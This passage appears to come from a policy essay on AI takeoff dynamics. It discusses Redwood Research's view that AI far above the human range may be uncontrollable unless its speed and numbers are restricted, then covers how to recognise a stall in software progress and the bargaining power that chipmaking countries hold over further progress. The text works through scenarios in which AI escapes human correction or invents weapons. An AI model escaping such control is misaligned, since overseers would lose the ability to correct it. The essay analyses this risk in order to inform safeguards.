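Redwood Research thinks the systems in the last column would probably be uncontrollable. AI four standard deviations above the human range might "just barely be controllable", but only if people heavily restricted its speed and numbers and checked much of its work. The AI in the middle column is slightly less capable than that, so people might still be able to correct it if the company had accepted such limits beforehand. A company racing through a software burst would have little reason to accept them.

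The estimate could easily be wrong by enough to reverse this conclusion. The figure of 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude comes mainly from how much better GPT-4 did than GPT-3.5 on human exams. Comparing brain size with IQ suggests 2 to 6, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. At 2, three orders of magnitude would put AI about 5 standard deviations above the best people, close to the systems that Redwood Research considers uncontrollable. Software progress may also continue past three orders of magnitude, since Redwood Research's median estimate is six in the first year.

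The AI would also keep running during a stall. Those 50 million researchers could design chips, speed up suppliers or invent weapons, so the danger could grow while the software barely improved. People would have to use the time both to restrict what existing AI does and to prepare for the next system.

### Recognising a pause

A stall in software progress might look like the end of the takeoff. In the median simulation, effective compute rises by about four orders of magnitude a year near the start. If software then stopped improving and hardware growth continued at its present pace, the rate would fall to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Test scores would flatten, and people who had doubted the takeoff would feel vindicated. New chips would make the stall harder to identify, because data centres already under construction would keep adding some compute.

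The developers would probably know whether they lacked ideas or only chips, but their public statements would be weak evidence, since they need investors to believe that progress will resume. A better test is whether the same methods produce better results again when a company uses them on a much larger set of new chips. If they do, hardware was the obstacle, and more hardware is likely to restart the acceleration. If AI developers kept investing in chipmaking while test scores were flat, that would also be a clearer sign than such investment is today, because ordinary demand would explain it less convincingly.

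If investors think the stall is permanent, they might cancel orders. The stall would then last longer, but governments would feel less pressure to use the time. Davidson and colleagues note that few people have planned for scenarios in which strongly superhuman AI comes only after long delays and industrial expansion.

### Who controls the next stage

During a software burst, whoever owns the most chips and the best algorithms is in control. Davidson and colleagues expect that to be the United States, and possibly a single company. When progress depends on better chips, the firms that make them gain influence, and so do the governments of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. When progress depends on more factories, mines and power plants, influence spreads further, to countries such as China and the Gulf states that can expand industry quickly and have permissive rules.

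This would give the chipmaking countries something to bargain with. For example, the Dutch government could refuse to export new lithography machines until a developer accepted outside inspectors. A refusal would only slow the next stage, because the developer would keep its existing chips and existing factories would keep producing. It would work best if Taiwan, Japan and South Korea joined in, because the developer might otherwise get better chips from machines already installed.

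That bargaining power would not last. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that no country can make advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. But a country whose economy was already growing explosively might accept the loss. If breaking off trade cut its output to a third and output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It could also avoid a sudden loss by reducing its dependence gradually, and AI that outperformed the best engineers would make the rediscovery easier.

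The chipmaking countries would also have good reasons to cooperate. Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, because most workers and factories are there. American AI might direct German workers in German factories, and if several AI companies competed for the business, the German firms could keep most of the profit. Governments in that position may prefer a larger share of the gains to a slower takeoff. The United States and its allies already restrict exports of AI chips, and they might use their joint control of the supply chain to speed up and outgrow authoritarian rivals.

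An agreement would become harder to reach as more countries gained a say. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Binder expects that if some countries refuse to automate, others will automate and collect the profits. The chipmaking democracies would therefore have the most influence while progress still depended on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. These democracies would need to settle their terms before the software burst ended, since better chip designs can reach production within months.
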